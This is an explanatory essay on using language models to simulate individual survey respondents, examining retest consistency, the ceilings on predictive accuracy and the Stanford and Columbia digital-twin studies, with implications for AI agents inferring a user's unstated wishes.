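# Simulating Individual People with Language Models, and What Their Own Inconsistency Says about Predicting Their Wishes

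## Predicting what a particular person would say

Researchers can use a language model to predict how a particular person would answer a question. They give the model information about the person, such as the transcript of a long interview or completed questionnaires, ask it a further question, and compare its prediction with the person's actual answer. Social scientists hope to use such simulations to test survey questions, public messages and policies before taking them to real people. The technique is also relevant to how an AI system acting for someone should behave when that person's instructions do not cover the situation.

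Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University drew attention to the subject with *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They simulated 1,052 Americans whom they had interviewed at length. In the first version of the paper, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The authors have since rewritten the paper around a newer model, with a new title and new figures. They still compare the simulations with people's own repeat answers, which is necessary because people often answer differently the second time.

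### A yes in June and a no two weeks later

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman answers yes to a survey question about whether the law should let doctors painlessly end the life of a patient with an incurable disease if the patient and family request it. Two weeks later she takes the same survey again and answers no. The researchers have also given a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview about her life, and the model predicts yes.

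It is hard to say what the model got right. Park and colleagues score their simulations against people's first answers, so under their main rule the prediction counts as correct. Against her second answer, the same prediction would count as wrong. It certainly matched the box she ticked in early June. It may also have matched a leaning, if she would say yes on most days and took the second survey on one of the other days. Perhaps she holds a settled view in favour and misread the question the second time, or perhaps she changed her mind, and yes was true of her in early June but false by the end of the month.

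The model may have predicted this answer correctly without using the interview. The question comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, whose codebook lists it as *letdie1*. In 2024, 748 respondents answered yes and 310 answered no, so a model that ignored the interview and guessed yes for everybody would also have got this answer right.

None of this matters much to a pollster who only wants to know how many people ticked yes in June, but it matters a good deal to anyone who means to act on the woman's behalf. Stanford HAI distinguishes AI agents that do things for people, such as making payments, reserving flights and ordering groceries, from agents that simulate people. An agent of the first kind also has to predict what its user would want when it runs into a situation the user never considered. Suppose the woman has told an agent to find her the cheapest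 flight to her sister's wedding, and the airline cancels it overnight. One remaining seat costs three times as much and gets her there for the ceremony, while a cheap one gets her there for the dinner. She is asleep and the fares are about to change, so the agent has to estimate which she would want, a question she has never answered for anyone, and act on that estimate.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the parties a model serves its "principals": Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users. Any system with principals will meet cases they did not foresee. If a principal would answer a question about such a case differently two weeks later, a prediction that matches one of her answers may commit her to what she happened to think that day.

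Predicting what a person would say also differs from predicting what she would want. The survey question is about what the law should allow doctors to do for patients in general. A woman might support such a law but refuse the procedure for herself, or oppose it and then ask for the procedure when in great pain. A correct prediction of her survey answer is evidence about her wishes, but its strength depends on how closely the survey question resembles the decision at hand.

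### Terms for a person and her answers

A **simulation** of a person is a language model that researchers have prompted or trained with information about one real individual and then asked to answer as that individual would. Some authors call this a "generative agent" or "digital twin." The model guesses the person's answers from text about them and is not a copy of their mind.

A **held-out question** is one for which researchers withhold the person's answer from the model so that they can check its prediction. The model may still be given the person's answers to related questions. In one of the designs that Park and colleagues used, a model predicting someone's view of sex before marriage had access to that person's answer about sex in the early teens. The difficulty of a held-out question therefore depends on what other information the model has.

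**Retest agreement** is the share of questions to which a person gives the same answer on two occasions. If the woman answers a hundred questions in June and gives the same answer to eighty of them two weeks later, her retest agreement is 80%. The remaining 20% is her response instability. Park and colleagues mention measurement error, uncertainty in the respondent and real change over time as possible causes of instability, but counting mismatches doesn't show which of these are responsible.

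Her **response propensity** is the probability that she would give each possible answer if someone asked her the question on a given kind of occasion. This probability can depend on the occasion. She may lean one way on a web form after lunch and another way in a hospital corridor. Two answers are not enough to determine her propensity. If her chance of answering yes is *p* on both occasions, and the occasions do not influence each other, the chance that she gives two different answers is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% if she is evenly split, and still 18% if she says yes nine times in ten. An undecided person will therefore often give one yes and one no, but a fairly decided person will sometimes do so too.

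An **underlying attitude** is a stable state of a person that her answers report, with or without error, just as the readings on an imprecise bathroom scale vary while the person's weight stays the same. Explaining the woman's two answers by an underlying attitude assumes more than explaining them by a propensity, which only summarises what she would say. It assumes that she has an attitude behind her answers, and that some of them are mistaken because they don't match it.

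A **determinate answer** is a single answer that is correct as a matter of fact about the person, whether or not anyone has asked. It differs from an underlying attitude, and a person can have one without the other. The woman might have a stable attitude of being torn, with real sympathy for the dying and real distrust of doctors who hold such a power, which neither answer on a yes-or-no form would express. If she changed her mind on the twentieth of June, there may have been a determinate answer on each date but no single attitude that lasted through both.

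### The instruments

Three sets of questions recur in the research on simulated individuals, and they ask people for different things.

The General Social Survey (GSS) consists mostly of questions about people's opinions and the facts of their lives. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, launched it in 1972 and surveys a representative sample of American adults, at first every year and now every two years (NORC, *The General Social Survey*). Its topics include civil liberties, crime, morality, national spending and psychological well-being (NORC, *About the GSS*). Park and colleagues took 177 questions with fixed answer options and six that call for a number from the core that NORC repeats in each round.

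The Big Five inventory asks people how strongly they agree, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), that each of 44 short phrases describes them. *The Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John and Srivastava, 1999) prints the phrases, which include "Is talkative" and "Tends to be lazy". The inventory measures five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. A person's score on each trait is the average of eight to ten ratings, some of them reversed.

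In the economic games, people make choices with money at stake. Park and colleagues used five games, counting the two roles in the trust game separately, and told participants that a bonus would depend on their choices in one of the five.

| Game | What the participant decides |
|---|---|
| Dictator game | How to split $5 with another participant, who has no say |
| Trust game, first mover | How much of $3 to send to another participant, who receives three times the amount |
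| Trust game, second mover | How much of the tripled sum to send back |
| Public goods game | How much of $4 to put into a pot, which the organisers double and divide equally among four people |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate or defect: $6 each if both cooperate, $4 each if both defect, $8 for a lone defector and $2 for the partner |

In the public goods game, each dollar a player contributes returns only 50 cents to her. A player who cared only about her own earnings would therefore contribute nothing, but if all the players contributed everything, the group would double its money.

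What counts as a correct answer differs for opinions, self-descriptions and choices. If a woman rates herself as talkative, her friends can disagree, and they may be right. If she says that the law should let doctors end a patient's life on request, nobody else is obviously in a position to correct her. If she sends two of her three dollars to a stranger, the transfer itself is the data, so she cannot have misreported it, though she might choose differently next time.

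### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers measure how well a model predicts a person's answers by comparing its predictions with the person's actual answers to held-out questions. They report the share that match or, for numerical answers, the average size of the error. The result is specific to the model, the information it was given, and the set of questions, and a better model can change it within months.

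*How well could anything predict them?* The limit depends on the evidence available, whichever model is used. For example, the GSS asks people for their astrological sign. Someone who has read the woman's life story but does not know her birthday can do little better than one guess in twelve, while someone who knows her birthday can be certain of the answer. Some answers may remain uncertain even with all the evidence that anyone could gather beforehand, because they depend on how she happens to read the question that day. Researchers commonly use retest agreement as a stand-in for the best attainable score, on the reasoning that a model can hardly be expected to predict a woman's answers more accurately than she repeats them. Whether that is true depends on what the model is meant to predict and how the researchers score it.

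A model's accuracy can't settle whether the woman has an opinion to predict. Her astrological sign is a fact even if every model that lacks her birthday gets it wrong. And if she has no view about doctors and dying patients, but ticks the first box whenever a form bores her, her answers will be easy to predict and she will give the same ones on a retest. A model that predicts them well will have learned only how she fills in forms.

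The 85% figure shows how easily the three are confused. It is a model's accuracy divided by people's agreement with themselves, so it combines a measurement of the model with an assumption about the limit. A reader who concludes that the simulation captures 85% of what a person thinks also assumes that the person had a definite thought behind each answer.

What the agent with the cancelled flight should do depends on why it has trouble predicting the woman's answer. If the model is weak or knows too little about her, a better model or a longer interview will help. If her answer depends on how she feels that morning, more background will not help much, and the agent should wake her up. But if she has no preference yet between the ceremony and the money, she will have to form one on the phone, and her decision may depend on how the agent puts the choice to her.

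## Whether a person's own consistency is a ceiling

A predictor can score higher than retest agreement, the usual estimate of the best attainable score. Retest agreement is the score a researcher would get with a crude method, predicting that the woman will repeat her early June answer two weeks later. Suppose she says yes to the question about doctors and dying patients nine times in ten. The researcher would then be right 82% of the time, because the June answer would sometimes be one of her noes. A friend who predicted yes every time would be right 90% of the time.

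### The best possible guess

Let *p*ₖ be a person's propensity to give answer *k*, and suppose that each answer is independent of the last. The chance that she gives answer *k* on both of two occasions is *p*ₖ × *p*ₖ. Adding up over all the possible answers gives her expected retest agreement:

*A* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²

The best possible predictor knows all these probabilities. It cannot know which answer will come up on the day, so it does best to name the likeliest one every time. If *m* is the largest of the probabilities, this predictor is right with probability *m*, and *m* always lies between *A* and the square root of *A*:

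*A* ≤ *m* ≤ √*A*

The left-hand inequality holds because replacing one of the two factors in each square by *m*, which is at least as large, cannot decrease the sum. The new sum is *m* × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) = *m*, since the probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand inequality holds because *m*² is one of the squares in the sum, so *m*² ≤ *A*, and taking square roots gives *m* ≤ √*A*.

Studies report averages over many people and questions, and the inequality holds for averages too. If *m* is at least *A* for every person, the average *m* is at least the average *A*. At the other end, the average of *m* is at most the average of √*A*, and an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. (If two people have agreements of 100% and 64%, the roots average 90%, while the root of their average is 90.6%.)

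Park and colleagues found an average retest agreement of 79.5%, so the best attainable accuracy on their questions lies between 79.5% and 89.2%. Their most accurate prompted simulation, which had both the interview and the survey answers, reached 72.8%, about 7 to 16 points below that limit. A better simulation could exceed 79.5%. Its normalized accuracy (accuracy divided by retest agreement) would then be above 1, and about 1.12 at the top of the range.

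The top of the range is a little lower for questions with only two answers, because the less likely answer must take all the remaining probability. Solving *A* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)² gives *m* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2. Judging from the study's item-by-item figures, people repeated their answers to the question about doctors and dying patients about 90% of the time, so the best predictor could be right 90% to 95% of the time.

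Applying these formulas to each type of question in the study gives the ranges below. The last column is for a smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

| Type of question | Retest agreement | Best attainable accuracy | Interview and survey simulation | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered answers (80 questions) | 72.3% | 72.3% to 85.0% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
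| Two answers (52) | 88.4% | 88.4% to 93.8% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Unordered categories (18) | 86.0% | 86.0% to 92.7% | 83.1% | 85.7% |

On the unordered categories, the trained model is within a third of a point of people's own consistency. There may be another seven points to gain, in which case that consistency is not a ceiling.

### Two populations that both repeat 77% of their answers

Where the limit falls within the range depends on how the inconsistency is spread among people. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked respondents the same questions twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Most of the repeated questions were choices between two options, each described by a list of randomly chosen attributes. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer.

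Several quite different populations could produce a self-agreement rate of about 77% on a yes/no question. If everyone has a leaning and answers in line with it 87% of the time, two answers from the same person agree with probability 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77%. A predictor given each person's leaning would be right 87% of the time. The self-agreement rate is also 77% if 54% of people always give the same answer and the other 46% answer at random, with equal odds of yes and no, because the first group always agree with themselves and the second do so half the time. But in that population even the best possible predictor would be right only 77% of the time, since it would predict every answer from the first group and half of those from the second.

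| Population | Retest agreement | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans 87 to 13 | 77% | 87% |
| 40% are certain, 60% lean 74 to 26 | 77% | 84% |
| 54% are certain, 46% toss a coin | 77% | 77% |

Two answers per person are not enough to distinguish these populations, but four could be. Retest agreement is a strict ceiling only in the last row, where inconsistent people have no leaning. This is because the proof replaces *p*ₖ by *m*, which leaves the sum unchanged only if all the answers a person ever gives are equally likely. With more than two options, such a person need not be indifferent among all of them. For example, retest agreement is also a strict ceiling for someone who wavers evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree" and would never disagree.

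On single questions, simulations have already matched people's answers more often than people repeated them. One GSS question asks whether the respondent's mother worked for pay for as long as a year while the respondent was growing up. In Park and colleagues' older runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the interview simulations matched 97% of the answers, while the normalized figure of 1.05 implies that people repeated about 92% of theirs. The researchers later dropped this question from the scoring because the interview had asked nearly the same thing, but it is a good test of the arithmetic. Most people presumably know whether their mother had a job, so the mismatches are probably slips with the form or doubts about what counts as work. If everyone slips four times in a hundred, two answers agree 92% of the time, and someone who knows the facts matches a single answer 96% of the time, which is close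 to the simulations' 97%.

### Errors and correlations

Park and colleagues score the economic games by average error, after rescaling choices to run from 0 to 1. Participants' second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average, so a predictor that copied the first choice would have an average error of 0.21. A better predictor would guess the median of the choices a person tends to make. Two choices can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the median, so this predictor's average error is at least half of 0.21. It is also at most 0.21, because guessing the median does at least as well on average as copying an earlier choice. The smallest attainable error is therefore between about 0.10 and 0.21. The simulations' errors were higher, from 0.27 to 0.29.

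For correlations across people, psychologists have a standard treatment called classical test theory. It splits an observed score *X* into two parts:

*X* = *T* + *E*

*T* is the person's "true score", the average she would get if she could take the test infinitely many times without being changed by it. *E* is the error on this occasion, which averages zero and is unrelated both to *T* and to the error on any other occasion. Despite its name, a true score is only an average of what the person would say, so she can have one without having an underlying attitude.

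Reliability is the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *X*. Scores from two test occasions share only *T*, so the correlation between them equals the reliability. A perfect predictor would supply *T* itself. The covariance of *T* with *X* is the variance of *T*, so their correlation is the standard deviation of *T* divided by that of *X*, which is the square root of the reliability. Park and colleagues report a retest correlation of 0.76 on the questions with ordered answers, so the limit for a predictor is √0.76, or 0.87. This limit is higher than the retest correlation because a person's earlier and later scores both contain error, while a perfect prediction contains none.

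Here the limit is a single figure instead of a range, because everybody has an average. Using the average can make a prediction look better than it is. A woman who answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half on a five-point scale has a true score, or average, of 3, which is an answer she never gives. A model that predicts 3 for her may do well if researchers measure correlation, but it will be wrong every time if they count exact matches.

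A simulation also has noise of its own, since a language model may answer differently when researchers run it again. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how to allow for noise on both sides. His correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of people × reliability of simulation)

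For the simulation with interview and survey answers, the observed correlation on ordered questions was 0.64, and the correlation between two runs of the model was about 0.98. The correction gives 0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98), which is 0.74, the figure Park and colleagues report. On the yes/no questions, where people's retest correlation was 0.88, it turns 0.76 into 0.82. (These are "latent" correlations, which estimate how closely two graded leanings would correlate if the ticked options were only coarse readings of them.)

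Park and colleagues give the corrected correlation of 0.74 in the same sentence as people's retest correlation of 0.76, but the two are on different scales and shouldn't be compared directly. A corrected correlation has a maximum of 1, because the correction has already removed the noise, so 0.74 should be compared with 1, and the raw 0.64 with 0.87. Squaring 0.74 gives 0.55, so the simulation accounts for a little over half of the stable variation between people.

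The part of the correction that accounts for the simulation's inconsistency also deserves some suspicion. Given only the interview, GPT-4o reached a raw correlation of 0.51 on the ordered questions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.57. After correction they were nearly level, at 0.65 and 0.66, because GPT-4o's answers varied much more from run to run. The corrected figure estimates what a researcher would get by averaging many runs, not what they would get from a single run, which is the raw figure.

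Spearman's correction can also show that people's inconsistency does not explain a simulation's poor predictions. Within each economic game, participants' choices on the two occasions correlated at 0.44 on average, so a perfect predictor could have reached 0.66. The interview simulation reached 0.11, or 0.19 after correction. People's choices in these games were erratic, but the simulation also failed to predict most of what was consistent in them.

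### What a retest takes for granted

This arithmetic assumes that the two answers are independent draws from the same propensities. Jenke and King set out three conditions for a retest: nothing relevant has changed in between, the respondent does not remember the first occasion, and the people who drop out are as consistent as those who stay. The first two conflict, because a long gap gives people time to forget the question but also time to change their minds.

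*Real change* lowers retest agreement. If the woman changed her mind on the twentieth of June, her two answers differ even though a good predictor could have got both right. The lower end of the range still holds, because expected agreement becomes the sum of the products *p*ₖ*q*ₖ, where *q*ₖ are her probabilities on the second occasion, and this sum cannot exceed *m*. The upper end no longer holds, since somebody who switches from a firm yes to a firm no has an agreement of zero but was perfectly predictable on both occasions.

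Jenke and King avoided the problem by repeating the question within minutes, and 23% of answers still changed. On the two-answer questions in the Stanford study, only about 12% changed over two weeks. The kind of question evidently matters a great deal, as most people have come across the question of capital punishment before but nobody has had to choose between two invented candidates.

*Memory* raises retest agreement, which can make the lower end of the range too high. If a woman answers questions by tossing a coin in June and repeats those answers from memory two weeks later, she agrees with herself every time, but no predictor could have got her first answers right more than half the time. If participants in the Stanford study had repeated one answer in ten from memory and answered the rest afresh, their agreement without memory would be about 77% rather than the measured 79.5%, and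 the range would fall to 77% to 88%.

Jenke and King took their design from Clayton and colleagues, who gave such surveys to 9,472 people, none of whom mentioned seeing a repeated question. But a question about helping patients to die may be harder to forget than a list of random attributes. The first interview may also change later answers even if it isn't remembered. In *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017) used GSS records from 2006, 2008 and 2010 and found convincing evidence that taking part once affects later answers to at least some of the survey's questions. This could raise or lower agreement, because someone who thinks the question over at home may settle on the answer she gave or decide that it was wrong.

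*Selective dropout* raises the figure if the people who leave are less consistent. Of the 1,458 people whom a recruitment firm invited back for the second round of the Stanford study, 1,052 completed it. Nobody knows how consistent the other 406 would have been, but Park and colleagues found that their first-round answers were harder to predict. The interview and survey simulation scored 68.3% on them, against 72.8% on those who stayed. The people who left also gave the usual answer to fewer of the twelve comprehension checks in the economic games, 7.4 on average against 8.5, which suggests that they were paying less attention.

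If the missing people's retest agreement was lower by the same four and a half points, the figure for everybody would change only slightly, to about 78%. Without any such assumption, overall agreement could be anywhere from 57%, if the missing people repeated none of their answers, to 85%, if they repeated all of them. Jenke and King were similarly cautious with a 1948 election survey, and could conclude only that between 11% and 33% of respondents had changed their reported vote choice within a month.

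A further condition matters when the prediction draws on something the person said around the time she gave the answer. If she was gloomy in early June, a passing mood may have affected both the interview and the first survey. The simulation can then infer the mood from the transcript and use it to predict her survey answers. Two weeks later the mood has gone, so her retest agreement is low while the simulation's score is high. In the extreme case, where her answer depends entirely on a mood that is equally likely to be good or bad, her agreement is 50% and a model that could detect the mood would score 100%, well above √*A*.

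Scoring the simulations against people's second answers is a way to look for this, because whatever a simulation had gained from the mood of the first occasion should disappear. Park and colleagues tried it:

| Simulation given | Against first answers | Against second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 70.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Survey | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 60.3% |

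The demographic simulation's score barely fell, as expected, since it used only age, sex, race, party and ideology. The scores of the simulations that were given survey answers fell the most. Those answers came from the same questionnaire, and the person may have given them minutes before or after the answer being predicted. So up to two points of the 72.8% may reflect how the person answered on that day in June rather than how they answer in general, although real change over the two weeks would have the same effect. The second column also allows a fair comparison with the crude predictor from the beginning, since both use first-round material to predict second-round answers. Copying the person's first-round answer scores 79.5%, and the best simulation scores 70.7%.

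### Comparison with the GSS's own panels

The GSS has interviewed some of its respondents three times, at two-year intervals, which lets researchers separate measurement error from real change. In the simplest version of the method, let ρ be the reliability of a question and *s* the correlation between people's true scores in neighbouring waves. Answers from neighbouring waves then correlate at ρ × *s*, and answers from the first and third waves correlate at ρ × *s*², because the true scores have had two intervals to drift. Dividing the square of the first correlation by the second gives ρ. The method assumes that a question is equally reliable in every wave and that change builds up step by step, so it gives a wrong estimate if people drift away from an opinion and then return to it.

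*Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey* (Hout and Hastings, 2016) estimated reliabilities from the panels that ran between 2006 and 2014. Park and colleagues matched 131 of their questions to these estimates. The questions that were less reliable in the long panels also tended to be less consistent over two weeks. But the two-week correlations averaged 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the reliabilities, and were higher on 108 of the 131 questions. Real change cannot explain this difference, since it would have lowered the two-week correlations. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants remembered their first answers, or that people answer more consistently on a web form than to an interviewer.

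They conclude that their retest, if anything, overestimates how predictable a single answer is, and so sets a demanding standard for the simulations. This is right about memory, but it overlooks that the limit for a perfect predictor is the square root of the reliability. Even if the long panels are correct and the reliability of these questions is really 0.73, a perfect predictor would reach √0.73, or 0.85. People's own consistency was 0.81, with whatever help they had from memory, which is still below that limit.

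Reliability also varies greatly from question to question. Hout and Hastings found 15 items with reliabilities below 0.40, most of them about racial and gender discrimination or racial stereotypes. On a question with a reliability of 0.40, no predictor can do better than a correlation of 0.63, so a simulation that reached 0.6 would be close to the limit. The same correlation on the questions about family origin, which have an average reliability of 0.98, would mean that the simulation had missed most of the predictable variation.

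## How far the results carry over to new questions and serious choices

The agent handling the cancelled flight has to predict the woman's answer to a question nobody has asked her, and she will care more about the outcome than about her survey answers. Either difference could make the survey results a poor guide. What the model knows about her may have little bearing on the new question. Higher stakes may also make her more consistent, and so easier to predict, or less consistent, because the choice is hard.

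### The Twin-2K-500 dataset

Park and colleagues have not released their interviews, but a team at Columbia University has published *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from which anyone can build simulations. The team asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions in three sessions a week apart, then repeated 88 of them in a fourth session, two to four weeks after the participants first saw them. The four sessions together took almost two and a half hours. More than half of the questions came from personality tests. The rest covered demographic facts, cognitive ability, attitudes to money and risk, classic experiments on errors of judgement, and purchases.

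The 88 repeated questions were also the held-out ones. In 40 of them the person decided whether to buy a product at a given price, and the other 48 came from the experiments. In one of those 48, the person said whether they would drive to another store for a discount, which people are more willing to do when the saving is a larger share of the price. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini the person's other 412 answers and asked it to predict the answers to these 88.

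Their scoring marks yes/no predictions as right or wrong but gives partial credit for numerical ones. A numerical prediction scores one minus its distance from the true answer, measured as a share of the scale's range. If the woman answers 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 3, the prediction scores 83%. On this measure the simulations averaged 71.7% and people's own second answers averaged 81.7%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of about 88%.

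That figure is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would have scored 59.2%, which is a normalized accuracy of 72%. The simulations covered 56% of the distance between random guessing and people's own consistency. Other models and other ways of presenting the information gave scores between 68% and 72%.

The simulations also drew on facts that most people don't know. In one experiment, people saw a high or a low number and then estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number pulled their estimates toward it, but 98.8% of the simulations gave the correct answer, 54, which only about one person in ten knew. Across the 16 experiments, the simulations reproduced about half of the effects found in people.

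Experiments like these have been in textbooks for decades, and researchers have published results from the General Social Survey since the 1970s. A language model may therefore be able to predict how people usually answer such questions without any information about the person. It can't draw on published answers to predict whether this woman would pay triple to attend her sister's ceremony, because nobody has written about that choice.

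### Nineteen further studies of the same people

The Columbia group then tested simulations on less familiar material. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies run between April and June 2025 with members of the Twin-2K-500 panel. *Science Advances* published a revised version in 2026 as *Digital Twins Are Funhouse Mirrors*. Some of the studies repeated published work, while others were unpublished or newly designed. Topics included privacy, luxury goods, news, hiring and political donations. The researchers specified 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing a person was to share a particular article or how likely they were to apply for a particular job.

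This time the full GPT-4.1 received all 500 of each person's earlier answers, and its predictions averaged 74.8% on the partial-credit scale. With only 14 demographic facts it scored 74.6%, so the other 486 answers added 0.2 percentage points. With no information about the person it scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

Including all the answers made more difference to the correlations. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues correlated the predicted answers with the real ones across people. The average correlation was 0.197 with all the answers and 0.145 with the demographic facts alone. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the predictions gave some indication of who would answer higher than whom. The indication was weak, since a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

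Correlation can rise without accuracy improving because it doesn't depend on how high or low the predictions are overall. Peng and colleagues give the example of two demographically similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, missing each by one point. A model given more information might predict 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order but still misses each by one point. On the actual question, giving the model the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

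People's inconsistency cannot explain most of the shortfall. Peng and colleagues measured each of the 164 outcomes only once, so nobody knows how reliable those measurements are. But a perfect predictor would be limited to a correlation of 0.2 only if their reliability were as low as 0.04.

More likely, the 500 answers contained little information about these outcomes. Peng and colleagues tested this with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. They trained it separately on each outcome, using the same 500 answers and the actual responses of up to 650 other participants. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. A larger training sample might have raised it, since 650 people are not many for a method with 500 inputs. Still, XGBoost did only modestly better than a language model that had not been given anyone's responses to the question being predicted.

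In the same comparison, XGBoost needed responses from about 180 people to match the language model's correlation, so the language model is useful when fewer responses are available. The agent with the cancelled flight has no sample of 180 travellers who have faced this choice, and a weak prediction may be the best available to it.

Stronger models did not improve the results. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini including Gemini 3 Pro, and a GPT-4.1 they had trained further on the Twin-2K-500 data. The ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero did best overall, reaching a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 75.2%.

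Familiarity with published research did affect the simulations. People tend to stick with the default option, and the simulations showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a new version of it. A simulation that reproduces a famous experiment's result may have learned it from the literature.

### Errors that matter for one person and errors that matter for a sample

Peng and colleagues group the simulations' failures into five distortions, some of which matter more than others for predicting an individual. The first is that the simulations were too similar to each other, with answers that varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues suggest that future simulations should vary as much as people do.

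A researcher needs that spread to get a realistic sample, but not to predict one woman's answer. A forecaster who can barely tell people apart will do best by predicting something near the average for everybody, because guesses further from it would mostly be wrong. If the correlation between predictions and answers were 0.2, the predictions with the smallest squared error would vary only a fifth as much as the answers.

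The second distortion, stereotyping, matters more to an individual. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fully informed simulations' answers differed from the real people's by 0.252 on average, but from the demographic simulations' by only 0.132. Some of the difference from real people is unavoidable, since people's own answers in Twin-2K-500 differed by 0.18 when they were asked again. But the small difference from the demographic simulations suggests that the model still answered largely as it would for anyone of the same age, sex, income and politics.

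The simulations were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

The remaining two distortions shifted the predictions toward answers that were better informed and more calculating than people's own, and toward answers that were more trusting. The simulated answers more often described other people as fair, and they showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern about targeted advertising. An agent with the same leanings would tend to overestimate how comfortable its user is with leaving a decision to software.

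### Why the Stanford results look better

Park and colleagues found that detailed information about a person raised accuracy on the GSS from 60.4% to 72.8%. This twelve-point gain is not directly comparable to Columbia's gain of a fifth of a point because the two teams measured different things.

Some of the difference is in the scoring. On most GSS questions Park and colleagues counted exact matches, so a near miss earned nothing. Columbia's partial credit lifts every score and squeezes them together. Two of the Stanford measures can be put on the Columbia scale by dividing the average error by the length of the answer scale:

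| Questions | Demographic facts | Fullest information | People's own second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five traits (Stanford) | 83.8% | 88.3% | 92.5% |
| Economic games (Stanford) | 73% | 71% | 79% |
| 164 outcomes (Columbia) | 74.6% | 74.8% | not measured |

The gain on personality remains after the conversion, at four and a half points, about half the distance to people's own consistency. There is no gain on the games. So the scoring method accounts for part of the gap between the teams, but the choice of questions matters even within the Stanford study.

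Correlations can be still more misleading, because researchers calculate them in two ways. They can correlate predictions with answers across people for one question, or across questions for one person. The second kind is usually higher. A model with no information about the woman may still predict that almost everyone sends more in one game than in another, and that alone will produce a good correlation for her. In the Stanford games, people's repeat choices correlated at 0.90 by Park and colleagues' headline measure, but at only 0.44 across people within each game. The headline figures for simulations with interviews or surveys were 0.45 to 0.50, while the interview simulation reached 0.11 within each game. The within-game figures are more relevant to what distinguishes this woman from other people.

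Columbia's demographic baseline was also harder to beat. It included income, education, employment, marital status and religious attendance. The Stanford baseline used only five facts about each person and did barely better than predicting the most common answer for everybody.

The choice of model probably explains little of the difference between the Stanford and Columbia results. The Stanford results come from Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer than GPT-4.1, but even the older GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.51 with the same interviews. The Stanford team's latent correlations run somewhat higher than Columbia's ordinary ones, but hardly by enough to explain the gap between 0.2 and 0.5.

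The remaining factor is how closely the information relates to the question. Park and colleagues measured this by having Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 participants' interviews and label whether each person had stated or implied their answer to each GSS question. Participants had stated 10.5% of their answers, and stated or implied 41.4%. For example, one participant never said whether she had a supervisor at work, but she said she had been on disability benefits for about 17 years.

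Coverage varied a great deal by subject:

| Type of question | Interview states or implies the answer |
|---|---|
| Self-descriptions in the GSS | 72% |
| Facts and behaviour | 70% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 24% |
| Choices in the economic games | 5.5% |

The interviews helped most where they covered the answer, and not at all in the games. On GSS questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview simulation was still about five points more accurate than the demographic one. This gain is much smaller than the overall one, but it is the Stanford evidence most directly relevant to cases a person has not considered. The model that made the predictions also labeled which answers were stated or implied, so the labels may have missed hints that it used.

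### What Park and colleagues reply

The rewritten Stanford paper directly tests for several of the Columbia distortions. One test compares each simulation with a generic one that has no information about the person. The demographic simulation agreed with the generic one on 75% of answers and with the real person on 61%, which fits Peng and colleagues' account. The simulation given the interview and survey answers agreed more with the person (73%) than with the generic one (64%).

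A second test measures whether a simulation is closer to the person or to the demographic prediction for someone like them. Simulations built from people's short descriptions of themselves leaned towards the demographic prediction by 15.6 points, while the combined simulation leaned towards the person by only 3.6 points.

Richer information also narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, and the gap between income groups fell from 3.7 to 2.6. These smaller gaps are no wider than the differences between those groups in people's own consistency. The exception was religious attendance, where the gap grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

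These results show that a simulation can do more than repeat a stereotype. But Park and colleagues ran the tests on the GSS, where the person's other answers were often close to the one being predicted, so the results don't show that a simulation can do the same on questions like Columbia's. The combined simulation predicted choices in the games no more accurately than the demographic one, and it erred towards choices that earn more money, as Peng and colleagues also describe.

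Park and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such information would not be worthwhile if the interview was about fashion and the task was about exercise. They also disclose that three of them founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, that another holds shares in it, and that a fifth co-founded a different simulation company. They designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

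### Relevant information and large amounts of it

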